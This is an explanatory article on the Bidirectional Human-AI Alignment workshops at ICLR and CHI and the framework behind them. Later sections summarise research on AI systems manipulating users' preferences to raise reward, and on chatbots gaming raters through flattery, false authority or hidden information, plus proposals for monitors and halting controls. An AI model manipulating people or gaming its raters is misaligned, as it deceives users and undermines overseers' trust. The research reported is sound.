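# The Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment workshops at ICLR and CHI

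## What the workshops are and who runs them

Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (BiAlign) is a series of academic meetings on how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems adapt to each other. Hua Shen, a computer scientist now at NYU Shanghai, started it with colleagues from universities and technology companies. The series consists of a workshop in Singapore and a discussion session in Yokohama, both in late April 2025, and a workshop in Barcelona in April 2026.

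Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. In a common version, a chatbot's developer pays people to compare pairs of its answers, then trains it to produce more of the kind they preferred. This is one-way alignment, because the developer adjusts only the system and treats people's preferences as given. The organizers object that people change too. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns how to phrase requests, comes to trust some answers more than others and may change a few opinions, all of which alters the feedback the next system learns from. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the series, therefore describes bidirectional human-AI alignment as both aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. The second means helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to these systems.

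The workshops took place at two conferences in different fields. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a leading conference in machine learning (ML), the study of systems that learn from data. It met in Singapore on 24–28 April 2025, according to ByteDance Seed's *Call for Papers for ICLR 2025 Workshop* (2025). CHI, formally the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the main conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. It received 6,730 papers for 2026, up from 5,014 the year before, and accepted 1,702, according to CHI's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026).

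At both ICLR and CHI, a workshop is a small conference within the main one. A team of researchers proposes a topic, issues a call for papers, selects from the submissions and invites speakers. For 2025, ICLR took workshop proposals until 20 October 2024 and announced its choices on 2 December, which gave the successful teams just under five months to gather papers and plan the day. A special interest group (SIG) at CHI is a single discussion session on a topic, without submitted papers. The organizers' attendance figures for a SIG therefore count people interested enough to join a session, and aren't directly comparable with the number of papers submitted to a workshop.

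### The complaint behind the series

*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for the Barcelona workshop, gives the organizers' reasons most plainly. They pointed to three alignment workshops that ML conferences had hosted in 2024, on pluralistic alignment (roughly, alignment for people whose values differ), human feedback, and representation alignment (how far people and machines represent the world in similar ways). The HCI community's voice, they wrote, had been "notably absent" from such events. By the organizers' account, the people designing alignment methods were working largely without HCI researchers, who study what people want from a system and how it affects them.

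This is plausible as a claim about HCI in particular, but it would be wrong to say that ML researchers ignored the human sciences. Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues, in *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, invited cognitive scientists, behavioral psychologists and economists to an ML conference in July 2025, although their list of disciplines does not include HCI. Shen's group was also not the only one to see a gap. ICLR (2025) also hosted a workshop on "Human-AI Coevolution" in Singapore in April 2025, and its organizers asked for papers on topics close to Shen's: people's expectations of AI, their trust in it and the principles for designing it.

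### ICLR 2025 in Singapore

The first workshop began at 9 a.m. local time on Monday 28 April 2025, the last day of the conference. ICLR's website shows 6 p.m. on Sunday 27 April, which is the same moment in Pacific time.

*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists fifteen organizers. Six of them, including Shen, had also written the framework paper together. The largest group works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language: Diyi Yang of Stanford, Antoine Bosselut of EPFL in Lausanne, Joyce Chai and Ziqiao Ma of the University of Michigan, Sherry Wu of Carnegie Mellon and Marti Hearst of Berkeley. Wu and Hearst also work in HCI. Furong Huang of the University of Maryland works in machine learning, and Dawn Song of Berkeley works in machine learning and computer security. Reshmi Ghosh is an applied scientist at Microsoft. The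 HCI researchers are Tiffany Knearem, now at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, Michael Xieyang Liu and Yang Li of Google DeepMind, Andrés Monroy-Hernández of Princeton and Tanu Mitra of the University of Washington. The team is quite mixed for an ML conference, and Shen works in both AI and HCI.

The topics leaned more toward AI than the team did. The organizers listed ML techniques first: reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), interactive learning and multi-task learning. Next came value specification (stating what people value in a form that a system can use), methods that keep a human in the loop, and alignment methods for post-training, when developers shape the behavior of a model already trained on large amounts of data. The organizers also asked how to evaluate alignment while it is being adjusted and how to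 maintain it across diverse populations. Nearly everything on this list is a way of changing or testing the AI system. The idea that people adapt too recurs throughout the organizers' description, but they named no technique or method for that half of the subject. This emphasis may have been sensible for an ML audience.

Seven invited speakers gave keynotes, which ICLR lists by number. They included Been Kim (*Keynote 1*, 2025), a Google DeepMind researcher who works on making neural networks understandable to people. Frauke Kreuter (*Keynote 2*, 2025) brought in survey research, a field that has studied for decades how to ask people what they want without distorting the answer. Kreuter holds a chair in statistics and data science at LMU Munich and a second post at the University of Maryland, and was then president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Hung-yi Lee (*Keynote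 3*, 2025) specializes in speech and language models at National Taiwan University. Brad Myers (*Keynote 4*, 2025) directs the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon and has worked on user interfaces since the 1980s. Dan Bohus (*Keynote 5*, 2025), of Microsoft Research, builds systems that interact with people in physical spaces.

The biography for Pavel Izmailov's *Keynote 6* (2025) describes Izmailov as a researcher at Anthropic who had contributed to its Claude 3.7 model and, before that, to OpenAI's o1 models. At OpenAI, Izmailov had also worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the question of whether a weaker supervisor can successfully train a stronger model. Richard Ngo, who is known for writing on the risks of advanced AI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the last talk in the series, *Keynote 7* (2025). Ngo, Kreuter and Izmailov then appeared with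 Tammy Masterson in the *Panel Discussion with Experts* (2025).

ICLR published no titles or abstracts for these talks, so its programme shows who spoke but not what they argued. Myers is the only one of the seven speakers whose career lies squarely in HCI, though Bohus and Kim work close to it. The organizers had set out to bring an HCI perspective to an ML conference, but HCI researchers were a minority of the keynote speakers.

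Shen, Chai, Li and Bosselut gave the *Opening Remarks* (2025) and the *Closing Remarks* (2025) and announced the paper awards. Authors presented their work at two poster sessions that doubled as coffee breaks. In their later proposal, Shen and colleagues reported more than 100 submissions.

### CHI 2025 in Yokohama

CHI ran in Yokohama from 26 April to 1 May 2025, so the SIG fell in the same week as the ML workshop in Singapore. Ten of the SIG's eleven organizers had also organized the workshop; the exception was Yun Huang of the University of Illinois. Ma, Bosselut, Chai, Song and Furong Huang organized only the workshop, and all five work on language or machine learning.

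*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the abstract for the session, describes existing alignment research as AI-centered, static and unidirectional. Shen, Knearem and colleagues wanted to outline emerging areas of research on bidirectional alignment, propose a blueprint of goals and challenges for the field, and set up a shared platform where people from HCI, AI and the social sciences could work together. Their keywords included value-centered design and the social impact of alignment. Reinforcement learning and post-training, which were prominent in Singapore, do not come up.

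A single session is little time to draw up a blueprint for a field, so the SIG's aims make most sense as an invitation to a longer conversation. According to Shen and colleagues, the SIG drew over 100 participants and filled the room, and many who could not get in asked for the materials afterwards. The organizers cited this turnout in arguing for a full workshop at CHI the next year, so they had a reason to present it well. The turnout is good evidence that HCI researchers were curious, but weaker evidence that they were ready to do the research, since people can attend a SIG without committing to any further work.

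A reading list and a channel on the messaging service Slack outlasted the week. The list covers both 2025 meetings and is hosted on Shen's account, huashen218, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the organizers' count, the channel had more than 250 participants when they wrote the proposal for 2026.

### CHI 2026 in Barcelona

The third meeting was a full workshop at the HCI conference. CHI (2025) scheduled it for Wednesday 15 April 2026, in two sessions, from 14:15 to 15:45 and from 16:30 to 18:00. It was one of 69 workshops that year, and several others dealt with related questions: human oversight of AI systems, the auditing of language models, human expertise in red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for failures), and how to keep people from trusting AI too much or too little. Knearem and the other organizers of another workshop, on user interfaces for AI agents, listed "bidirectional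 alignment" between human and AI activity as one of their questions. By 2026, HCI researchers had plenty to contribute on alignment, though they often didn't use the word.

Only four of the team's eleven members, Shen, Knearem, Mitra and Li, had organized the Singapore workshop. Myers, a keynote speaker there, joined as an organizer, as did Jenny Liang and Yike Shi, two younger researchers with Carnegie Mellon ties. The other new organizers were Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, who studies the psychological effects of AI on its users; Divy Thakkar and Anoop Sinha of Google; and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, who leads partnerships and research there on the risks and social impacts of AI.

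Shen and colleagues built the programme around four themes:

- **Value-centered alignment objectives.** Which human and societal values should guide the process, and how can HCI help turn words like fairness or agency into technical requirements?
- **Interfaces and interactions for alignment.** What can designers build that lets people steer and criticize an AI system? One of the organizers' examples is jury learning, a method from 2022 in which the person deploying a model chooses whose judgments it should reflect when people disagree. Another is a 2023 study of AI systems that phrase their explanations as questions, which improved people's ability to spot faulty logic.
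- **Evaluation and societal impacts.** How should researchers measure alignment when trust and collective well-being count as well as technical performance? Here the organizers cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model affected its users' own views.
- **Dynamic co-evolution.** How have the goals of alignment shifted as people and AI systems adapted to each other, and what would it take to sustain alignment over the long run?

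The human side of alignment has more substance here than in the Singapore list. Explanations framed as questions are a way to change how people think, and the co-writing experiment is a warning that AI systems may already be doing this without being asked.

The plan for the 180 minutes also differed from the 2025 format. It reduced the number of keynotes from seven to two. Ahmad would speak in the first session and Elizabeth Churchill, an HCI researcher at MBZUAI, in the second, for 20 minutes each. Authors would have 20 minutes for lightning talks between the keynotes and 20 minutes for posters later. Group work would take up the largest share, 65 minutes. In the first exercise (35 minutes), participants would map the problems they saw, connect ideas across disciplines and sketch solutions. In the second (30 minutes), teams would turn those discussions into the outline of a paper or a short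 position piece, which they might later develop for submission to a venue such as CHI. The welcome and closing discussion would take up the remaining time. The organizers wanted the collaborations to continue after the workshop.

The organizers planned for 30 to 50 people on site, few enough for this kind of group work and fewer than half the number they reported at the SIG. Everyone else would have recordings and the Slack channel. The organizers also intended to publish a report on the discussions and to collect the accepted papers in a journal issue, an edited volume or online proceedings. These plans come from a proposal written months before the event, and CHI's own list is also a schedule drawn up in advance, so neither shows how many people came or what the groups produced.

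The organizers described Barcelona as the HCI home of their second workshop and promised a companion for the ML community. The closest match, which had not yet taken place in early December 2026, is a full-day workshop in Sydney on 11 December at NeurIPS, another big ML conference. Shen, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) announced it in *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*. Song is again an organizer, alongside the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the programme already lists 38 contributions. The theme and the people fit the promise, but the link is an inference, because the name BiAlign does not appear and the organizers have not described the meeting as the companion.

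### Hua Shen and the NeurIPS tutorial

Shen is first on all of these lists of organizers, and the Barcelona proposal credits her with initiating both 2025 meetings. According to NYU Shanghai's *Hua Shen*, she studied information security in Beijing and management science at Renmin University, then completed a doctorate in informatics at Pennsylvania State University between 2019 and 2023. Her publications from those years include studies of whether AI systems' explanations help the people who read them. She then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Michigan and the University of Washington, which link her to other organizers. Chai and Ma are at Michigan, and Mitra co-founded the Washington research center to which Shen belonged. Shen joined NYU Shanghai as an assistant professor in fall 2025, some months after the first two meetings.

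That December she took the subject to a much larger ML audience. On 2 December 2025, she and her colleagues taught a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), at NeurIPS in San Diego. According to the slides, Shen gave a five-minute introduction and then spoke for 25 minutes on value alignment and on AI systems that keep a human in the loop. Mitchell Gordon of MIT and OpenAI, who had led the work on jury learning, covered pluralistic and collective alignment in 35 minutes, and Adam Kalai of OpenAI covered evaluation and oversight in another 35. Bengio then spoke for 20 minutes, arguing for the safety of what he calls Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. A half-hour panel followed with Bengio, Song and three others. The tutorial's title doesn't include the word "bidirectional", and none of its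 five parts is explicitly about how people adapt to AI.

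## The framework behind the series

The bidirectional framework took up only a few of the tutorial's slides, but the paper behind it had a poster session at the same conference the next day. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) first appeared in June 2024 as a systematic review, a survey with stated rules for finding and selecting literature. For NeurIPS 2025, Shen and colleagues recast it as a position paper, a format for arguing how a field should proceed. They now argued that researchers should define alignment explicitly, and in a way that accounts for how people and AI systems change each other. The review of more than 400 papers remained as the evidence.

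The authors, now 21 instead of 24, also changed "aligning humans to AI" to "aligning humans with AI" and listed societal adaptation alongside cognitive and behavioral adaptation. In 2024, their definition of this direction included both investigating how people adapt to AI and helping them do so. The version that Shen and colleagues showed in the tutorial includes only helping them adapt. The omission matters because a researcher can investigate how chatbots change their users without wanting anyone to change, whereas helping people adapt presupposes that some adaptation is good, a claim that needs its own defense.

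### Two directions and four questions

Each direction has two research questions. Aligning AI to humans covers what people value and how they express it, and then how developers build those values into a system. Aligning humans to AI covers how people learn to perceive, explain and criticize AI, and then how people and societies change their behavior in response to it. The four questions break down into 11 sub-questions and 27 dimensions, such as implicit feedback or AI literacy. Fourteen of the dimensions concern aligning AI to humans, and 13 concern aligning humans to AI.

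An AI tutor for school mathematics raises all four questions. The school first has to decide what it wants. Pupils may want quick answers, parents better grades, and teachers a class that can solve the next problem alone. They can express these preferences through explicit feedback, by rating the tutor's replies, or through implicit feedback, as when a pupil skips every hint and opens the solution. The developer then has to build the chosen values into the tutor, perhaps by training the model on sessions written by good teachers, instructing it to give a hint before an answer, or adjusting it to each pupil. Afterwards the developer can test the tutor on a benchmark or with real classes.

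Pupils have to learn that a fluent explanation can be wrong and how to check it. Their teachers might audit the tutor for bias against children who write in a second language. Behavior also changes over a year. Pupils may practice more, or give up sooner because help is always there. Teachers may set different homework, and the school may write rules about what counts as a pupil's own work.

Shen and colleagues place AI tutors only under behavior change, which shows how broadly they define the human side. Someone who learns programming from an AI tutor has not necessarily adapted to AI in any interesting sense. They also put copyright in AI-generated work, job losses and government regulation under the same question. Regulation is an odd fit, since a law on AI mostly makes developers change their systems. So this direction is closer to a list of ways people and AI affect each other than to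 a second kind of alignment. The breadth helps with sorting papers from several fields, but the definition supplies no test of whether a particular group of people is well aligned to AI. Shen and colleagues do list ways to measure parts of it, including comparisons of human-AI teams with people working alone, measures of mental workload, and large opinion surveys.

### Why the goal is values

Researchers use words like "intentions", "preferences" and "values" almost interchangeably when they describe what AI should be aligned with. Shen and colleagues distinguish six possible goals, following a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel.

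| Goal | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Instructions rarely capture everything I care about, so the system may pursue a poor substitute |
| Intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or irrational, or mean harm |
| Preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | People prefer some things that harm them, and adjust their preferences to their circumstances |
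| Desires | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences they observe, so the method is no longer strictly empirical |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing might be in my interest, and different people's interests conflict |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Someone has to specify the values, and someone has to decide who gets to choose them |

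The framework takes values as the goal of alignment, following Gabriel, who considered them the best goal available at present. If a pupil types "just give me the answer" to an AI tutor during a test, that instruction doesn't settle whether the tutor should comply, and neither does any preference shown by the pupil's past clicks. Values can settle it because they allow for a moral judgment about the request and its effect on other pupils. The framework also accepts the difficulties of this view. In this example, the school still has to decide whether parents, teachers or pupils have the final say.

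Shen and colleagues base their account of values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable goals or conduct that holds across situations and guides how people choose and judge. They preferred this theory to others, such as Moral Foundations Theory, because it applies across many cultures, covers both individuals and groups, and was already familiar in language research. The version they presented at NeurIPS has 4 high-order types, 10 motivational types and 56 detailed values. The high-order types are openness to change, self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature).

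Schwartz did not develop his theory with AI in mind, so the team also worked from the bottom up, extracting the values studied in the papers under review and mapping them onto the theory. This took some interpretation because papers used different names for the same value or studied its opposite, such as bias instead of fairness. The result has 5 high-order types, 12 motivational types and 69 example values. The new high-order type, "Desired Values for AI Tools", contains usability (accessibility, adaptability, low cost) and human-likeness (transparency, autonomy, awareness). Transparency is a strange example of human-likeness, given how little people can report about their own thinking. The team comes close to this point elsewhere, observing that checking an AI system's honesty may require inspecting its internal workings, a stricter standard than anyone applies to people.

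This taxonomy doesn't match its goal. The goal is what an AI system morally ought to do, but Schwartz's list describes what motivates people, so it includes pleasure, wealth and social power. An AI tutor might serve a pupil's ambition without having any ambition itself. Shen and colleagues see part of the problem and warn that people may not want AI to encode some values on the list, such as social power. They add that people rank their values, and that the ranking guides what they do when values conflict. The list includes both independence and achievement, but someone still has to decide which one the tutor should favor when a pupil is stuck the night before an exam.

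### How the team selected and coded the papers

The review began with 34,213 records, nearly all from three online libraries of computing research. The team focused on papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 at CHI and three other HCI conferences, the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences, and ICLR and NeurIPS for machine learning. They excluded workshop papers. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, was not among these venues.

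A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut the records to 2,136, about 6% of the total. The keywords fell into twelve groups: people, AI, language models, alignment, values, trust, interaction, visualization, explanation, evaluation, feedback and ethics. Shen and colleagues say they kept any paper with at least one keyword. That can't be the whole rule, because the keywords include "model" and "algorithm", and nearly every ML abstract contains at least one of them. They probably required words from several groups, but another team could not repeat the search without knowing the combination.

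Next, the team read titles and abstracts and kept papers that could help answer at least one of six questions:

1. Which human values have AI models been aligned with?
2. How can researchers quantify or model those values?
3. How can developers integrate them into AI?
4. How have studies improved people's understanding and evaluation of alignment?
5. How should designers build interfaces for people and AI to collaborate?
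6. How can developers adapt AI to groups with different values?

This left 411 papers, about a fifth of those that passed the keyword search. The team also excluded work on audio, video and pure computer vision, along with studies of robots, autonomous vehicles, wearable devices and games. Most of the remaining papers study English-language text systems.

The six selection questions are close to the four that organize the framework. Questions 1 and 2 correspond to the question of what people value, 3 and 6 to building values into AI, 4 to understanding and criticizing AI, and 5 to part of the question about behavior. The corpus therefore isn't independent evidence that alignment research falls into these four parts, since the team searched for papers of roughly those kinds. Four of the six questions concern values in AI systems, and none covers how AI changes people or society. The team partly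 made up for this gap by reading papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI ethics, from which they added a category for regulation and policy that their original collection had not covered.

Shen annotated all 411 papers, and twelve colleagues each annotated a share, so that every paper had two readers. Knearem led a team for the HCI papers, and Reshmi Ghosh led one for the NLP and ML papers. Shen then proposed a first version of the framework, which the readers and senior advisers revised. Once the framework was final, two authors independently coded each paper for which of its dimensions the paper investigated. They agreed with probability 0.78.

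This is raw agreement, which includes matches that two coders would produce by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose p is 0.78 for a single dimension. If each coder finds that dimension in half the papers, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.56, which is moderate. If each finds it in a fifth of the papers, chance agreement rises to 0.68, because both mostly answer "no", and kappa falls to about 0.31. If each finds it in a tenth of the papers, chance agreement is 0.82, which is higher than the observed agreement. The 0.78 is an overall figure, and agreement on particular dimensions may have been better or worse. But the correction matters most for rare dimensions, which are the ones the paper goes on to describe as gaps.

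Shen and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms. They acknowledge limits in their filtering and say that no review could cover such a fast-moving field exhaustively. They say that they aimed to produce a framework, and that it can extend to robotics, vision, and disciplines outside computing, such as psychology and cognitive science. This defends the framework well, because a classification needs clear examples of each kind of work, and 411 papers supply plenty. It is a weaker defense of the claims about gaps, because a finding that few researchers study something depends on where the reviewers searched.

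### What the review found missing

On the AI side, most of the papers about specifying values relied on explicit feedback. Far fewer used implicit feedback or simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for the people whose views a developer wants. Developers mostly aligned models during training. Few studies adjusted a model at inference, when it is already answering users, or let users shape it while using it. Automatic tests of alignment were far more common than evaluations with people.

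Research on the human side also had gaps. Many studies helped people understand an AI system's decisions, but few taught AI literacy, the general skills that people need to use and criticize such systems. Most work on collaboration treated AI as an assistant less capable than its user, and little of it covered AI of equal or greater ability. Shen and colleagues also wanted more audits of AI for various ethical values, and considered AI's effects on behavior, relationships and society largely unexplored.

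The preference for explicit feedback and automatic tests is the most believable of these findings, at least for text systems, because the selection questions directly covered modeling values and evaluating alignment. The gap on social effects is much less certain, because the selection questions did not cover such work and much of it appears in social science journals that the team did not search. The exclusion of games also matters for AI that outperforms people, since chess and Go players had been learning from stronger programs for years. The team does cite one such study, by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, on how superhuman AI improved people's decisions by prompting more novel ones.

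Shen and colleagues call loyalty and environmental protection crucial for alignment but often overlooked. The count can support the claim that these values are overlooked, but even a well-measured gap is little evidence that they are important. Calling them crucial requires an argument about what an AI system should do, which isn't obvious for loyalty. An AI tutor that is loyal to its user might be more helpful, or it might help the user cheat.

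The corpus is also old for this field. It ends in January 2024, eight months before OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, so the finding about the inference stage may well be out of date. In the NeurIPS abstract, Shen and colleagues described the gaps more broadly as long-term interaction design, the modeling of human values, and mutual understanding. The underlying complaint may still hold. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, July 2026) argues that alignment methods still typically use static representations of people's preferences. It doesn't include a new count of papers, and it isn't fully independent of the workshops, because one of its seven authors, Tongshuang (Sherry) Wu, helped organize the one in Singapore.

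### Three challenges for future research

Shen and colleagues derive three challenges from these gaps, ordered from the near term to the long term. Under each challenge, they set tasks for both directions of alignment.

The nearest challenge in the framework is called the specification game. People can't write down everything they care about, so developers train systems on something simpler, such as approval from human raters, and the systems find ways to earn approval without doing what people wanted. On the AI side, the proposal is to choose which values to build in through democratic methods inspired by social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). Algorithms such as the Bradley-Terry model would then turn varied human judgments into training signals. On the human side, the proposal is to build interfaces that draw out people's values through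 conversation and detect signals they give unintentionally.

The Bradley-Terry model is an awkward choice for this job. In its basic form, it gives every answer a single score, r, and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If 60% of people prefer A, then A's score is about 0.4 higher. A system trained only to maximize the score will give everyone A, including the 40% who preferred B. The framework paper warns that preference datasets can favor the majority's values over those of marginalized groups. Developers need more than the model to decide when that is acceptable, and social choice theory might help.

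The second challenge is dynamic co-evolution. Developers would have to keep updating systems as values change, using limited data and without undoing earlier alignment. The paper suggests forecasting how values will develop and preparing systems for those changes. People would need tools to check AI's output, including on tasks they could not do themselves. They would also need ways to learn from more capable systems without losing their jobs or sense of purpose.

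In the tutorial, Shen and colleagues raised a problem for forecasting, using a 2024 model by Micah Carroll and colleagues. In the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning, the reward for an action stays fixed. In Carroll's model, it depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. An AI tutor rewarded for pupils' satisfaction could teach better, or it could lower their expectations. If it lowers their expectations, its forecast of what they will want may be perfectly accurate, but the developer still has to decide whether the old preferences or the new ones should count.

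The longest-term challenge is safeguarding co-adaptation, which concerns AI systems that take harmful steps on the way to a goal. Shen and colleagues want developers to break a system's final goals into intermediate actions that people can interpret and control, with reliable ways to halt or redirect the system. They also propose comparing what a system says with its internal activity, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with their pulse. Much of this is familiar from AI safety research. Aligning humans to AI here means preparing people to supervise it and stop it if necessary, by training them in simulated emergencies and giving them dashboards and alerts. Because people can't watch every deployed system, Shen and colleagues also call for automated monitors that learn what normal behavior looks like and flag departures from it, though any monitors that are themselves AI systems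 will also have to be checked for alignment.

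## Should people adapt to AI as well?

Many of these safeguards would make sense even to someone who thought that AI systems should do all the adapting. Shen and colleagues don't set out step by step why people should adapt as well, but their argument comes to roughly this:

1. Using AI changes what people want and do.
2. A system aligned to fixed goals therefore goes out of date.
3. So alignment must also cover the changes in people.
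4. People can steer the two kinds of change, in themselves and in AI systems, to mutual benefit.

The argument needs a further premise to get from 2 to 3. If a reader's taste in news changes, the developer of a news app can retrain it on the reader's latest clicks. This is still one-way alignment with more frequent updates, and it doesn't show that anyone should help people adapt. One good candidate for the missing premise is that people can't tell a system what they want until they understand it, which Shen and colleagues give as a reason for teaching people about AI. The other is that the system itself may cause the changes that its developer then updates it to follow.

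### Four kinds of adaptation

"Adapting to AI" can mean at least four things. A pupil with an AI tutor can learn how the tutor works, for instance that it sometimes makes up a formula. She can calibrate her trust, relying on the tutor more for the kinds of problem it usually gets right. She can change her behavior, perhaps by attempting each problem before asking for help. Her values can also change, so that she cares more about finishing quickly than about understanding.

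The first premise is easy to accept for behavior, since almost any useful tool changes what people do. But the claim that a fixed system goes out of date requires people's goals to change, or at least their standards for a good answer. A tutor doesn't need new goals just because a pupil learns to ask clearer questions. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on refining the instructions given to language models, cites evidence that people's standards for judging a model's output shift as they see more of it, which researchers call criteria drift. Someone who has read fifty AI summaries may want different things from a summary, but that is a much smaller change than a change in values.

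The claim of mutual benefit is strongest for learning and trust. If an AI tutor gets 95% of algebra problems right but only 60% of geometry problems, a pupil who checks its geometry more carefully is better off whether she wants good grades or a deep understanding. Changes in behavior are harder to assess, because whether it is good to practice less depends on what she is trying to achieve. If her values change, she will judge the result by her new values, and may welcome a change she would once have hated. Value change is therefore the strongest reason to think that a fixed system goes out of date, but it is also the change that people seem least able to steer well. Shen and colleagues mostly treat it as something to study, calling AI's effect on human values uncertain and asking researchers to keep examining it.

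### Which preference should a news app serve?

In a hypothetical example, a reader in January wants 60% politics and 40% crime stories. A news app shows more crime than that for a month, after which the reader wants 40% politics and 60% crime. The app now delivers exactly this mix, so it is perfectly aligned with the reader's new preference but off by 20 percentage points from the old one.

The app shouldn't serve 60/40 forever, because people are entitled to change their minds. But the reader's current preference for 40/60 isn't enough to make it right, because the app could then justify any change in preference by causing it. Asking the reader doesn't fully settle the matter either, because their taste has already changed by the time they answer. A sensible developer would probably serve the new preference if the reader came to it freely, but wouldn't count the reader's satisfaction as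 a success if the app had caused the change by overriding what the reader asked for. The developer therefore needs to know how the preference changed as well as what it is now.

Ordinary training gives a developer little reason to find out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the model described earlier, in which an AI system's actions can change how a person evaluates those actions. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over time maximizes the sum of R(θₜ), where θₜ is the reader's state at time t. Its recommendations affect θₜ, so it can increase the total by moving the reader into a state in which they click more.

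Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reader clicks on 5 stories a day with the old taste and 7 with the new one, but only 3 a day during the 30 days when the app is pushing unwanted crime stories. If the app leaves the reader alone, it gets 1,825 clicks in a year. If it changes the reader's taste, it gets 90 in the first 30 days and 2,345 in the remaining 335, a total of 2,435. The two strategies are even on day 60, so an app that maximizes clicks would change the reader's taste only if it planned more than 60 days ahead.

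Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two possible states, where the system can't return to the first after entering the second. If influencing the person leads to a higher long-run average reward than the best available without influence, then influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it.

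They then compared eight possible goals for an AI system whose users can change. All eight have problems, which also arise for the news app.

| Goal | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
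| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
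| Privileged reward | One state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Any strong disagreement can rule out everything except inaction |

Initial reward can go badly wrong, even though it looks like the obvious way to protect the news reader. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, a system serving those preferences will keep feeding him conspiracies and will draw him back if he recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so serving his initial wish changes him into someone who regrets it.

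The usual way of training chatbots is closest to final reward. Raters compare answers after reading them, so a model can score well by persuading the rater. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models may do this by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

These results show what would be optimal in simplified models. They don't establish that any deployed recommender has learned to change its users on purpose, and real training may never find the optimal strategy. But they supply the premise missing from the argument for mutual adaptation, which is that retraining on fresh preferences is not always enough. A person whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same ones again.

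They also make the claim about mutual benefit harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems objectionable and influence that seems welcome. If Bob's conspiracies were replaced with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same. No formula based only on those numbers can distinguish manipulation from education. Influence is much of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, and Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that AI should avoid it entirely. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, since people help one another without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

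### How much do people change?

Two experiments tested parts of the first premise on people. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) looked for change on both sides of a conversation. Shen and Tanu Mitra, who helped organize all three BiAlign meetings, co-wrote it. The team recruited 266 adults in the United States and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. Another debated a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that the researchers had instructed to take the opposing side. A third debated a version that also had their demographic details, a short self-description and their earlier opinions. All three groups spent at least ten minutes on the task and rated their agreement before and after.

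| Group | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the chatbot's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are measured on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. Neither chatbot changed people's positions significantly more than the statement did (p = 0.48 for the standard version and 0.34 for the personalized one). The chatbots' own positions shifted much further, generally toward the participant's, but on average they ended closer to neutral and did not switch sides. Jiang and colleagues report analyzing 259 people, but the groups they list add up to 249.

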